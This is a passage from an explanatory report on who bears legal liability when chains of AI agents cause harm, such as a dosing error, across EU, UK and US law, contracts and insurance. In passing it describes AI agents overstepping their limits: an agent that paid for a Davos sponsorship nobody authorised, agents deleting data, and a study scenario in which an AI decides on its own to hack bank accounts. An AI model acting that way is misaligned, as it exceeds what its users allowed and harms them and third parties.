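The patient would be in a better position in Dublin because, under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software counts as a product and an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The Directive covers products that companies first supply or put into use in the EU after 8 December 2026. The older rules still cover earlier products, so a company may need to establish when it supplied a particular version of a model.

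National parliaments must turn the Directive into national law by 9 December, and some are late. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. The delay matters because a person generally cannot rely on an EU directive directly against a private company.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers AI systems and software that customers use online, as its recitals (explanatory paragraphs) make clear. Volunteers who supply free, open-source software outside a business are exempt, but a company that builds such software into its commercial product can be liable for a defect in that software. The directive does not count information as a product, so a developer might argue that its system merely supplied a wrong number. The patient would reply that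 she is suing over a defect in the software that calculated the dose, and that running this software started the treatment.

If the hospital buys the generator and reviewers separately and connects them itself, each developer is the manufacturer of its own product. The hospital may also count as the manufacturer of the whole chain, since the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. If one company sells the complete chain, it is liable for a defective reviewer it chose from another supplier, and that supplier can be liable too. A business that puts its own name on someone else's agent also counts as a manufacturer.

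A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider its foreseeable use, which could include use with records in pounds, and the foreseeable effect on it of other products likely to be used with it. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to do so. A reviewer sold to check drug doses fits that description more clearly than one sold to improve the style of computer code. The missed overdose is therefore relevant evidence against both AI reviewers, but not every miss is a defect, because the court has to weigh all the circumstances, including the instructions and warnings supplied with the reviewer.

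### Getting the evidence and proving the link

The patient still has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link, but the Directive gives her several forms of help:

- **Disclosure.** Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. It can also require a clear presentation, which would be valuable if the trace runs to thousands of messages.
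- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the defendant does not disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use.
- **Presumed causation.** If she establishes a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, she can ask the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both. She has to show that whatever she asks it to presume is likely.

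The defendant can rebut each presumption. The patient has a strong argument about the generator, since more than twice the correct dose looks like an obvious malfunction and serious bleeding is a typical result of too much blood thinner. The argument about the reviewers is harder to make, because it is unclear whether bleeding is also typical of a defect in software that should have noticed the overdose. The Directive does not define causation, so national courts may still have to ask what a non-defective reviewer would have done with the information it received.

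Disclosure also covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, which excludes deleted logs. A company that never kept a log might therefore avoid the presumption that applies when a company withholds one, although the patient could still rely on the excessive difficulty of proving the case. The AI Act's postponed logging duties for high-risk systems would help once they apply.

Several defences matter particularly in a chain. A component's manufacturer is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. If one company had sold the whole chain and designed it to remove units, the reviewers' developers could use this defence. A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. It would be weak here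 because a test using pounds would have exposed the error. A developer that still controls its software cannot escape liability by arguing that a later update introduced the defect.

Under the Directive, neither another party's act or omission nor a contract term reduces a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The developer of a defective generator therefore cannot reduce what it owes the patient by citing the hospital's missing unit.

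### The losses that remain a matter of contract

The Directive's protection depends heavily on the kind of loss, as these examples show:

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's injury and lost wages | Yes | Personal injury and the financial loss that follows from it |
| A consumer's family photos that an AI agent permanently deletes | Yes | Destruction of data not used for professional purposes |
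| Double charges and overdraft fees at the shop | No | Financial loss without injury, property damage or data loss |
| A company's deleted database | No | Professional data, and only natural persons have a right to compensation |
| A loan that a biased system refuses | No | Discrimination does not by itself create liability under the Directive |
| A retailer's lost sales during a bank outage | No | The loss is purely financial, and it belongs to a business |

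This leaves out most of the incidents at Amazon and the banks. A business that loses money because an agent deleted its systems will usually have to rely on its contract with the supplier, or on national law outside the Directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same distinction between harm to people and lost money, and reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses from an AI agent. The new rules may give a company using a chain little help after an expensive failure, even if it can clearly prove the cause.

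The European Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove through its own disclosure rules and a presumption of causation. It could also have helped people whose losses the product rules exclude. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that lawmakers were split over bringing the rules back.

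### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the system "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316, which added this section as a precaution, has been in force since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, states that nobody had yet tested this defence in court. AI companies had relied on other arguments, such as free speech and the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

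A defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The analysis illustrates this with an invented company that skips safety tests on navigation software for self-driving cars. When a car reaches an unmarked road closure, the software makes it accelerate, and a pedestrian is injured. The company cannot blame the software's decision, but it can deny that its testing was careless or argue that the carmaker should have fitted a manual override.

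If the overdose had happened in Sacramento, the generator's developer could not argue that its system had made the mistake independently. It could argue that it had sold the system only for metric records and could not have foreseen records in pounds, or that the hospital was at fault for removing the unit. These arguments may be hard to distinguish from the forbidden one. For example, testimony that "nobody could have predicted what the model would do" is evidence about foreseeability, but it comes close to blaming the model's autonomy. Courts will have to decide how general the foreseeable risk has to be, because nobody could predict this exact overdose, but a developer could easily predict that a dosing system would sometimes confuse units.

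TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that AB 316 would in effect create strict liability and did not explain how courts should compare fault when several parties are involved. The first objection is weak because the claimant must still prove the elements of the claim, and the final text preserves the other defences. The second is fair, since the bill removes one defence but does not help a court decide which of three developers caused the overdose. California's usual causation test, whether a breach was a "substantial factor" in the harm, gives a jury some flexibility when several causes combine, but the jury still needs evidence about each company's part.

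### Do chains of agents need new law?

In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that current rules assume the developer, deployer and user all know which AI system they are dealing with. That assumption fails when one agent chooses other agents while it works. Suppose the hospital had bought only the generator and told it to have every dose checked. On the night of the overdose, the generator chose two reviewing agents from an online directory, and nobody at the hospital or the generator's developer knew which ones.

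Srinivasan sees problems with three American doctrines. Under the component-parts doctrine, courts distinguish a part's supplier from the company that assembles the product, but here no company selected the parts. An employer's or principal's liability depends on authority, but no person authorised these particular reviewers. Several wrongdoers can share liability, but the patient may not be able to identify the reviewers' developers or show what each agent contributed.

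The first problem also arises in European law. A manufacturer is responsible for components that it supplied or consented to, but under the recitals, merely making a connection technically possible is not consent. If the generator's developer had let the generator use any reviewer in the directory, the developer could argue that the reviewers were outside its control. The patient could still sue the developer over the generator itself, because the miscalculated dose came from it.

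The patient could also sue the hospital. In England, the hospital's non-delegable duty doesn't depend on who chose the reviewers, and a court could find the hospital careless for letting software recruit unknown agents to check drug doses. The patient in Srinivasan's example would therefore still have a claim, despite the serious problem of proof that Srinivasan identifies. That problem is worse for someone with no comparable defendant to sue, such as a stranger whom a small company's agents defame.

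To address this, Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log at every handoff between agents and a verifiable identity linking each agent to its developer. Lawmakers would also set a rule for allocating liability, perhaps a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. The patient could use the logs and identities to find the two reviewers. Even if she couldn't find them, the presumption would let her start by suing the generator's developer.

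Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, thinks courts can adapt existing doctrines by looking at how the agent's actions relate to the user's plan. When a person controls each step, the AI is a tool and ordinary product law applies. When the person and the AI plan together, courts can borrow from the law on independent contractors, professional negligence and misleading advice. When the agent drifts from the task, they can borrow strict product liability and the rules for employees who leave their work for their own purposes. The interaction log shows when the agent departed from the task.

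This method works well for one of Yao's examples, in which a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos and it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. A court should be able to see from the log that nobody had authorised the purchase. The method suits the overdose less well, because the generator stayed within its task but miscalculated the dose. It could help a court decide whether hiring two unknown reviewers exceeded the hospital's instructions, but the court would still need the usual law on defects and carelessness to deal with the misread weight.

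Mukherjee and Chang propose a different way to establish who is responsible. Their "operational agency" uses an AI system's observable features as evidence about human conduct. The system's goals serve as evidence of intent, its predictions as evidence of foresight, and its safety design as evidence of the standard of care. A graph connects these features to the developers, deployers and users who shaped them. In their example, a user asks CreatorBot for a market report, and CreatorBot deploys ScraperBots that copy protected material. The bots cannot be sued, and each person involved can say that they did not decide to copy it.

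In the hospital case, the graph would usefully connect both reviewers' misses to the software that removed the unit. The generator's lack of a unit check would be evidence that its developer was careless. Foresight fits the graph less well, because the model's ability to recognise the danger when asked about pounds wouldn't establish that its developer foresaw the error. Even if the model couldn't recognise the danger, the developer might still have been careless not to test for the error. Like any causal model, the graph also depends on which variables the investigator includes.

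The Taskforce needs neither framework for the original example, in which the hospital chose all three systems. Under ordinary negligence law, a court could examine the hospital's choices, the developers' tests and the results of a replay. But according to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce concedes that courts may find it difficult to impose liability on AI providers for more autonomous systems, including those with several agents, without developing the law. The Taskforce and its critics therefore differ less over agents chosen at run time than their general conclusions suggest.

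### The cases so far

The closest decided cases involve only parts of a chain. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made, with no person involved at the time, at about 250 times the market price. The court held that the platform broke its contract with the trader by reversing the trades. To decide whether the trader had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew when writing the software. That approach is harder to apply to a model whose behaviour comes from training. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce would focus on the model's training data and on tests of its outputs.

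In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected this. In *Mata v Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had a duty to check the brief, so the court did not need to decide whether ChatGPT's developer was also at fault. The sanctions were meant to discipline the lawyers, not to compensate someone they had harmed.

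Two American lawsuits concern more serious harm. In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, about a teenager's death after long conversations with a chatbot, the court in 2025 allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage it asked only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. *Raine v OpenAI*, in which parents allege that ChatGPT contributed to their son's suicide, was still pending in California when Mandagere wrote in July 2026.

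None of these cases decided what the developer of an AI reviewer owes to someone harmed by an error the reviewer missed. English cases about human inspectors are a better guide. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor let a damaged ship sail after temporary repairs, and it sank. The House of Lords held that the surveyor's organisation owed no duty of care to the owners of the lost cargo. But in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft owed a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed. The patient in Leeds resembles the passenger, so she has a reasonable argument that the reviewers' developers owed her a duty. The shop's customers lost only money, so they would find it harder to make that argument against the bug reviewer's developer.

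## How is the loss divided among the companies in the chain?

When a court finds several companies liable for the same harm, someone has to work out how much each one pays. The injured person mostly needs to know whether the companies can pay at all. The companies also have to check the contracts they had already signed with each other, which can shift most of the loss from one to another.

### One loss and three companies

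Suppose the patient in Leeds wins her case over the overdose, and her loss is £1,000,000. The judge finds the hospital 50% responsible, the generator's developer 30% and one reviewer's developer 20%, and clears the other reviewer's developer. (Courts reach such percentages by judgement and don't need a formula such as the Shapley value.) By then the generator's developer is insolvent and can pay nothing.

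Under several liability, each company owes only its own share. The patient collects £500,000 and £200,000, and goes without the other £300,000. English courts normally apply joint and several liability when several wrongdoers cause a single injury. This lets her recover the full £1,000,000 from whichever company she chooses, probably the hospital. After paying, the hospital can bring a contribution claim to seek money from others liable for the same harm.

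The two solvent parties still have to share the missing £300,000. If they split it in proportion to their shares, 5 to 2, the hospital bears another £214,286 and the reviewer's developer another £85,714.

| Situation | Patient receives | Hospital bears | Generator's developer bears | Reviewer's developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay, under either rule | £1,000,000 | £500,000 | £300,000 | £200,000 |
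| Several liability, generator's developer insolvent | £700,000 | £500,000 | £0 | £200,000 |
| Joint and several liability, shortfall split in proportion | £1,000,000 | £714,286 | £0 | £285,714 |
| Joint and several liability, shortfall split equally | £1,000,000 | £650,000 | £0 | £350,000 |

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed American law for an experiment with mock jurors. They found that when one defendant cannot pay, its share is divided among the others in proportion to their own shares much more commonly than equally. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v Schlossman* (1983), for example, a California court raised two defendants' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80% because a third defendant could not pay.

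Joint and several liability can be harsh on a company with a small share of the responsibility. If the hospital were a private clinic that had also become insolvent, the reviewer's developer would have to pay the full £1,000,000 despite being only 20% responsible. The usual justification is that somebody has to bear the shortfall, and the patient had no say in choosing the suppliers.

Some American states compromise by making a defendant liable for the whole loss only above a threshold, often 51% of the fault. The hospital's 50% is below that, so the patient would receive £700,000. If the hospital had built the faulty reviewer itself, its combined share would be 70% and it would owe the whole loss. In *Spencer v Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the jury gave an employee 19% of the fault and the employer 45%. The court similarly added the two shares, which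 took the employer past the state's 60% threshold.

The injured party's own fault can also reduce what it recovers. Under comparative fault, a claimant who is 10% responsible for a loss of £1,000,000 recovers £900,000. Some American states bar any recovery once the claimant's share reaches 50% or 51%, and under the older rule of contributory negligence, any fault bars recovery. This is unlikely to affect a hospital patient, but it could easily affect a business that sues its supplier. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees two main considerations: whether the user was commercial, and how far it verified the AI's output. A company whose gate waives human review can expect its supplier to raise both.

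### Claiming the money back

In England, the hospital's claim would fall under the *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978*. Anyone liable for damage can recover a contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage, even if one is liable for negligence and the other for breach of contract. The court sets an amount that is "just and equitable" given each party's responsibility. It can excuse a party from contributing or order a party to reimburse the full amount.

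This wording gives judges wide discretion, which the Court of Appeal has narrowed. According to Litigation Letter's *Assessing contribution*, the court held in *Brian Warwicker Partnership v HOK International* that responsibility for the damage should carry most weight, and conduct that did not cause the damage should play a limited part. For example, if the reviewer's developer deleted its logs after the overdose, that might damage the developer's credibility without adding much to its share of the loss.

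Many defendants settle before trial. A hospital that settles in good faith can recover part of the settlement from the developer without proving its own liability, as long as it would have been liable if the patient's allegations were true. But it must still prove that the developer was liable. Travers Smith's *Percy v Merriman White and Mayall* explains the Court of Appeal's ruling on this point, which came in a dispute between lawyers. A hospital that wants to settle quickly should therefore preserve the trace first, since it may need to replay the chain to recover anything.

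In Dublin, the patient could rely on the European Union's new directive on defective products. Under Article 12, companies that are liable under the directive for the same damage can be held jointly and severally liable. Under Article 14, a company that has paid can pursue the others under national law. But if the hospital is liable only for carelessness, national law governs both its liability and how it shares the loss with the developers. If the liable companies are insolvent, countries may compensate victims from a special scheme, preferably one that taxpayers don't fund.

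Article 12 also protects small software makers. Suppose a manufacturer sells a dosing system that includes a defective reviewer from a 12-person startup, and the manufacturer pays the patient. It cannot reclaim any of that money from the startup if it waived the right by contract and the startup was a small enterprise (broadly, fewer than 50 staff) when it released the reviewer. The staff count includes partner and linked companies, so a tiny subsidiary of a large AI developer probably wouldn't qualify.

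The waiver gives the manufacturer a good reason to test the reviewer before including it. But the waiver only partly protects the startup, because the patient never agreed to it and can still sue the startup for her whole loss. National law would determine whether the startup could then recover the full amount from the manufacturer.

The shop cannot use these rules to recover its losses from the double charges. The directive excludes purely financial losses, and under the 1978 Act the shop can claim only from someone who is also liable to its customers. The coding agent's developer probably isn't liable to them. The shop therefore has to rely on its contract with the developer.

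### How contracts move the loss

Suppliers and customers divide losses mainly through three kinds of contract term. A liability cap limits how much one side can recover from the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from a specified kind of claim. A warranty is a promise about the product, such as that it will perform as documented, and the customer can claim damages if the supplier breaks it.

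OpenAI's terms for business customers limit what a customer can recover to what it paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' terms. The quoted terms make exceptions that include "gross negligence or willful misconduct" and each side's indemnities. ConductAtlas (2026) also quotes a clause under which neither side is liable for "indirect, punitive, incidental, special, consequential, or exemplary damages".

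Suppose the shop had bought its coding agent on similar terms for £30,000 a year. It spent £45,000 on customers' overdraft fees and emergency repairs, and lost £90,000 in sales to customers who left. The supplier would probably argue that the lost sales were consequential. Even if the shop proved a breach of contract and won on everything else, it would recover at most £30,000 of its £135,000 loss and bear the rest. The cap also gives the supplier less reason to prevent such failures, although the supplier may worry more about losing customers than about paying damages.

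The indemnities cover a different risk. In its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI promises to cover claims that a customer's use of API output infringes someone's intellectual property. That could help a publisher whose AI-written text copied a protected work, but it wouldn't help the shop. The promise also has exceptions. ConductAtlas (2026) quotes one for output that was "modified, transformed, or used in combination with products or services" from other suppliers.

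A company that uses another developer's model as its reviewer may catch more errors, but under this exception it may lose the indemnity if the reviewer rewrites the output. It is less clear whether a reviewer that only reads and approves the output is "used in combination" with it. The company could reduce the risk by having the reviewer raise objections and the original model make the corrections, or by negotiating a different clause.

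Other terms place responsibility on the user. In September, OpenAI updated its terms for Dots, its personal agents. ConductAtlas reports that the terms require users to give the agents clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor the agents, and make users liable for transactions the agents make on their behalf. If one Dot proposes a purchase and another approves it, the user would still have to pay.

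A cap can even affect a company that never agreed to it. Suppose a retailer buys a generator from one supplier and a reviewer from another, and loses £1,000,000 because both suppliers were careless. Its contract with the reviewer's supplier caps liability at £50,000, but its contract with the generator's supplier has no cap. The retailer recovers the full loss from the generator's supplier. Under the 1978 Act, that supplier can then claim no more than £50,000 from the reviewer's supplier, even if a judge thinks the two were equally responsible. A supplier joining a chain therefore has reason to ask what caps its customer has accepted from the others.

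The patient in Leeds has signed nothing, so no contractual cap limits her claim. But the hospital's contract with a developer could exclude or limit a contribution claim, and the 1978 Act preserves such terms. The hospital might therefore pay her in full and be unable to recover the developer's share.

Legislators can restrict these arrangements. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act on 14 May. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers discrimination claims over important decisions, such as those on loans, that an automated system materially influenced. From 1 January 2027, courts must divide fault between developers and deployers, and the law creates no new joint and several liability. A developer is liable only if the deployer used its system in a way the developer intended, documented,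 marketed, configured or agreed to.

The law also voids most contract terms that make one company cover another's liability for that other company's own discriminatory acts. A large developer could not use its standard terms to make a small bank pay for a biased scoring model. If another company's model reviewed the scores and missed the bias, that company's liability is harder to predict, because a reviewer that approves everything may not have "materially influenced" the decision. The state's attorney general can issue rules to clarify that phrase.

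### Insurance

Colorado still allows companies to insure against this liability. Insurance also matters to victims, because a small developer without it may be unable to pay a large award, leaving a shortfall like the missing £300,000. The patient bears that shortfall under several liability, while the other companies bear it under joint and several liability.

Ordinary business insurance may not cover the loss. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. *Liability Allocation in Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Shaik, 2026) describes how a robotic arm at a German car plant misjudged a component's position and injured a worker in 2024. The insurer cited a more specific exclusion, for "autonomous decision-making errors". The robot's maker, the AI vendor, the company that installed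 the system, the plant's operator and the component's supplier also denied liability, and the worker's claim took 14 months to resolve.

An exclusion like that can be hard to apply to a chain. If an AI system produces an error and an employee approves it, the insurer can call the loss an autonomous error and the company can call it an employee's mistake. A company should settle that point with its insurer before it removes the employee from the approval step. It should also ask its suppliers for proof of insurance, since a supplier's promise to pay is worth little if the supplier has no money.

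### How people divide blame when an AI is involved

In many American cases, jurors decide what percentage of the fault each party bears. Nguyen and colleagues tested how jurors might treat an AI system by asking 199 American adults to act as mock jurors. Each participant read two of four invented cases, which included a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and a loss of business data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that offered the AI system, the person who used it and the AI itself. They then learned that the law cannot hold an AI system at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

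At first, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. If the company has to answer for its system, as an employer does for its staff, it should take over the AI's whole share. But in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), the victim, the user or both took on part of that share.

One participant initially assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the company's AI. When the AI could no longer be blamed, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell even though nothing else had changed. If the loss were $100,000, the victim would recover $15,000 less under comparative fault.

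The 73% figure is based on the assumption that the company should absorb the AI's whole share of the fault. If we instead assume that the remaining three shares should grow in proportion, blame shifted to the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). Some of these shifts may have been people changing their minds, which can't be ruled out because no comparison group divided the fault again with the AI still on the list.

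In a chain, a similar shift could leave the employee who approves the output with blame that belongs to others, creating a moral crumple zone. The deployer, as the employer, would usually have to pay the employee's share, so that part of the loss would shift from the developer to the deployer.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors would adjust their findings to get a victim paid. They told some participants about a rule with a threshold, such as the 51% rule, and showed them a live calculation of who would owe what. Only 10 of 258 answers then crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who learned about rules without one. One participant raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, citing an assumption about data safety that was not in the case. Across all the rules, the share of findings that favoured the victim rose by a small but statistically significant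 3.9 percentage points. The effect might be larger in a real trial, where jurors see the injured person and discuss the case with each other.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants to rate each party from 0 to 100 instead of dividing a fixed total. In their basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides to hack bank accounts. Fifty participants rated how much each party caused the loss, giving the AI an average of 80 and the user 42. In a second experiment, when the user ordered the hacking, the user scored 82 and the AI 62.

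Two later experiments added more parties. In one, the AI's developer had either skipped its security tests or ignored the results. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions. Adding the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user and left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged.

In the other, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an agentic tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the tool scored 78 for causality, the model 69 and the user 25. The user scored 51 for the same request when the story described a single AI system. The two user scores come from separate groups recruited for different experiments, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. Even so, a deployer in court might benefit from describing its chain as many separate components, while the claimant might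 do better to describe it as one system that the deployer chose.

Blame moved towards users in the first study and away from them in the second. This may be because participants in the first had to assign the AI's share of the blame to others, while those in the second could still blame the AI. A court has to divide fault among people and companies, so the first task is closer to a juror's. The second may be a better guide to public opinion and to what a juror thinks before hearing the judge's instructions.

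### Who would take more care under each proposed rule

Liability rules also affect what companies do before anything goes wrong. Suppose an extra check costs £40,000 a year and cuts the yearly probability of a £1,000,000 overdose by 10 percentage points. It saves £100,000 a year on average, so it is worth paying for. A reviewer's developer that expects to bear 20% of the loss would save only £20,000, so it has no financial reason to add the check. The hospital expects to bear 50% and would save £50,000, which is more than the check costs. If only the developer can add the check, the hospital has to pay the developer to do it.

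Joint and several liability doesn't change this as long as every company can pay, because a company that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others through contribution claims. It matters when a partner might be unable to pay, because the others may have to cover that partner's share and so have a reason to check its finances, insurance and quality. The calculation also assumes fixed shares, but a judge may well assign a larger share to a company that left out an obvious check.

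Under Srinivasan's presumption of primary responsibility, the developer of the coordinating agent would expect to bear the whole £1,000,000, so it would have good reason to add the check, test the agents its system recruits and keep logs it could use to rebut the presumption. But the makers of the other agents might take less care if nobody could identify them and recover the money from them. The presumption also poorly suits a chain like the original one in Leeds, where the hospital connected the systems itself and no developer's agent coordinated them.

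A stricter version would hold a company liable even if it had been careful. Solicitors Journal reports that a Singapore government agency discussed strict liability for AI agents in a May 2026 paper without reaching a firm conclusion. Supporters value the certainty and the compensation for victims. Critics fear it would discourage companies from using agents and treat careful and careless companies alike. The second criticism applies less to a presumption that a careful company can rebut.

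Shaik proposes dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm, who could have anticipated it, and who knew about limitations that others did not. Every company with some control would then have a reason to use it, and companies could write these principles into contracts and insure against the resulting liability. The drawback is that applying the principles can take a long time. All the companies at the German car plant could have argued about control and foresight too, and the injured worker would still have been waiting. The third principle might also reward ignorance, because a developer that never tests its reviewer has no special knowledge of the reviewer's limitations. Courts could avoid this by asking what the developer should have known. Carro and Lagnado's participants came close to this approach when they judged a developer that skipped its tests about as severely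 as one that ignored the results.

Nguyen and colleagues favour joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care and helps to cause an indivisible harm. Careful parties would owe nothing, so the rule would give everyone a reason to take care, and the richest party would have another reason to choose its partners well. They acknowledge that the rule could burden smaller companies and slow them down. The rule would not help when jurors shift the AI's blame to the victim alone, as happened in 23 of the 97 answers. A careless user could also have to pay an insolvent company's share, which seems hard to justify if the user is an individual. The proposal leaves the split between the deployer and the model's developer to their contract, where a liability cap may already determine it.

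Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, doubt that one rule can work for every use of AI. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the setting, and they think the availability of insurance should affect how much liability is reasonable. The examples here support that view. A presumption would help a patient whose hospital's software had brought in unknown agents overnight. The shop knows who supplied its coding agent, so it would gain more from negotiating a higher liability cap.
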